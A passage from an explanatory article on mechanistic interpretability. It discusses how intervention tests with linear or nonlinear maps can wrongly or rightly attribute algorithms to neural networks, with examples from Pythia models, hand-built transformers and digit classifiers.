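Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a map can exist in theory and still be impossible to learn from data. They again used the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, with a reversible neural network as the nonlinear map. IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair separately was nearly perfect in every layer of the network being tested, whereas with linear maps it fell sharply in the third layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80%.

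For one algorithm, which holds the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their map was too small, because the hidden states do seem to contain the first object's identity.

They got more striking results with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. The two smaller models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with them too. Models of all sizes reached an IIA of 100% with random weights. These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

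Intervention tests share the problem of probe capacity. A flexible enough map can learn to carry out the algorithm, just as a large enough probe can learn to compute its target. Pimentel and colleagues reasoned that an unlimited probe could decode anything from a network that keeps its inputs distinct, and the theorem about maps relies on the same property.

Some of the remedies also apply here. In the largest Pythia model, the most complex map reached nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Simpler nonlinear maps reached it only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. So simpler maps worked as training progressed. A researcher comparing two algorithms can plot IIA against map complexity for each, and repeat the search on an untrained network. If a map does as well there, its score on the trained network is no evidence that the network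 learned the algorithm.

### Restricting the map

The most direct reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. Geiger and colleagues build this restriction into their definition. Under it, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of allowed maps, so a claim that omits the class is incomplete.

They illustrate the need for a limit with a circuit for the matching-pairs task. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without working out whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two values are equal, so a reversible relabeling turns the circuit into one that checks each pair separately. A researcher who allowed any relabeling would have to say that the original circuit implements an algorithm with a step the circuit doesn't contain. A linear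 map can't do this relabeling, because no weighted sum of the two values is 1 whenever they are equal and 0 whenever they differ.

One reason to use linear maps is that they have been enough to find variables for arithmetic, grammar, factual recall and other tasks. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model used in a nonlinear form. Linear storage is also plausible because later parts of a network can easily read information in that form. However, small recurrent networks store some variables nonlinearly, so a linear search could wrongly reject the right algorithm for a network like the arithmetic GRU.

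A wrong algorithm can also pass an intervention test that uses linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one unit to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The rest of the model doesn't use this unit. Suppose its value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the model chooses the verb using another direction, whose value is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1).

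Swapping along the direction halfway between the two, from the second sentence into the first, adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1), so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". This makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the model doesn't connect the two. The researchers also found features of this kind in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

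### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The map in the proof has to fix the outcome of every possible swap individually, which is an extreme form of memorization. A map that points to a variable the network uses should keep working on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with names, IIA was low for sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The directions that Wu and colleagues found in an untrained version of Alpaca also failed when the setting changed. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the best guides to which maps to allow.

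The new inputs have to differ in relevant ways. The maps that scored 100% on random Pythia models were tested on unseen sentences, but those sentences used familiar names. Testing on new inputs also doesn't rule out the false connection between gender and verbs, because the extra unit would be correct for any new noun, so the misleading swap would work there too.

### Accepting a tie, or merging the tied algorithms

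Some researchers would keep every explanation that passes the tests. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. They compare this to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this view more precise. They argue that evidence identifies a group of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart, and that researchers should report that group. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Researchers can still draw firm conclusions about whatever all the remaining explanations have in common. For example, if every remaining algorithm for adding three numbers computes x+y before it uses z,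 researchers can conclude that the network does too, even if they can't tell which of those algorithms it implements.

Simplicity might sometimes help us choose between two algorithms that both pass. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simple algorithm the network follows with a few exceptions can explain more than a complex one that fits perfectly because it treats every exception as a rule. One of their reasons is that only the simpler algorithm lets us call the exceptions errors. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity will single out one explanation, and ask whether having one extra step is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

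Another option is to treat the tied algorithms as one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the two XOR formulas that differ only by negation are equivalent, but the two algorithms for the hand-built network are not. A simpler network could hold only "A or B" and "A and B" in its hidden state and subtract the second from the first. That state would be the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it couldn't hold "A without B".

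Sun and Toneva also measured how similar algorithms are. They wrote six transformers by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They made 100 variants of each and tested whether the variants of two algorithms could be told apart from their hidden states alone. The similarity score is 1 if they never could be and 0 if they always could. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. A researcher who can't decide between two sorting algorithms may therefore still be able to show that a network sorts.

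Merging the two algorithms is reasonable if their differences don't matter for the question, but it can hide a disagreement that one more experiment would settle.

### Choosing the next intervention

The procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues, described earlier, finds such experiments. The researcher first sets a limit on how large an intervention may be. At each step, the researcher tests the smallest intervention for which two remaining candidates predict different results, then discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. The procedure stops when no intervention within the limit separates any two remaining candidates.

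Several candidates may remain at that point, but if the right one was on the original list, they all give the same answer as the network for every intervention within the limit, including those nobody ran. Checking the stopping condition doesn't require knowing which candidate is right, because the condition depends only on whether the remaining candidates disagree.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on 18 of their digit classifiers, which can rely on either shape or color. There were infinitely many candidates, each describing how a network's judgment depends on a digit's shape and color. The interventions recolored a digit or replaced it with another. Two candidates counted as disagreeing if their predicted output probabilities differed by more than 0.05.

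The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. It needed about 8 for networks that had learned to use color and about 21 for those trained with color matching size only half the time, because the outputs of the latter also varied with the handwriting. The total size of the changes averaged 4.0, compared with 5.3 when choosing at random among interventions that separate candidates and 33.9 when choosing at random among all interventions. The right candidate was on the list for 96% of the images, and the final guarantee was correct in all 1,728 runs on those images.

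This efficiency depends on every candidate predicting the result of every intervention. In these networks, a single known unit held the judgment for each digit, so all the candidates referred to the same parts. In most comparisons, researchers first have to find each algorithm's variables, and one algorithm may imply nothing about the part that another uses. In the hand-built XOR network, the algorithm that uses "A or B" makes no prediction about a swap of U, so the procedure would stop without ruling out either algorithm. The researcher would have to extend each proposal to cover both layers before any swap could separate them.

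The candidate algorithms are easier to tell apart in the arithmetic GRU. For the earlier swap from (9 + (4 − 3)), the cumulative algorithm predicts 16 and the recursive one predicts 4, so a single intervention can distinguish them.

### When the right algorithm is not on the list

The guarantee fails if the list leaves out the right candidate, and the procedure does not detect the omission. This caused the false guarantees described earlier, for three networks that bypassed a unit every candidate relied on. When the interventions changed only the pictures, Khanzadeh and colleagues got correct guarantees for the same networks. A wrong account of a network's internals can still predict how it responds to new inputs.

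Random checks at the end exposed most of those false guarantees. When the researchers chose every intervention at random, they found in 97% of runs that no candidate was right. If the surviving candidates are wrong about a share ρ of interventions, a researcher needs about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks to catch this with probability 1 − β. For example, a researcher needs about 60 checks to have a 95% chance of catching an error on 5% of interventions.

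This limit affects a comparison between two algorithms most, because its list is the shortest possible. Suppose a researcher initially gives algorithm A a 30% chance, algorithm B 30%, and all the algorithms nobody has written down the remaining 40%. The probe for A's variable then scores above 0.9. As in the earlier example, this happens in 90% of networks that run A and 5% of those that run B. Suppose it also happens in 90% of networks that run something else, perhaps because they compute the same variable in a different way.

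| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 42% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| Something else | 40% | 56% |

The result is strong evidence against B, but A is still less likely than an algorithm that nobody has proposed. The score was equally likely under A and under "something else", so the ratio of their probabilities hasn't changed. If such a score were rare in networks that run something else, the result would also favor A over "something else", but comparing A with B doesn't show how rare it is.

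Interventions have the same weakness if researchers record only which prediction came closer. If the GRU answered 12 after the swap above, the result would count as a success for the cumulative algorithm because 12 is closer to 16 than to 4, even though neither algorithm predicts 12. It is better to report how many swaps match only the first algorithm, only the second, both, or neither. A large "neither" group suggests that the right algorithm is not among the two tested, and the inputs in that group may show what to add. Li, Tan and colleagues found missing variables by grouping inputs according to which swaps succeeded.
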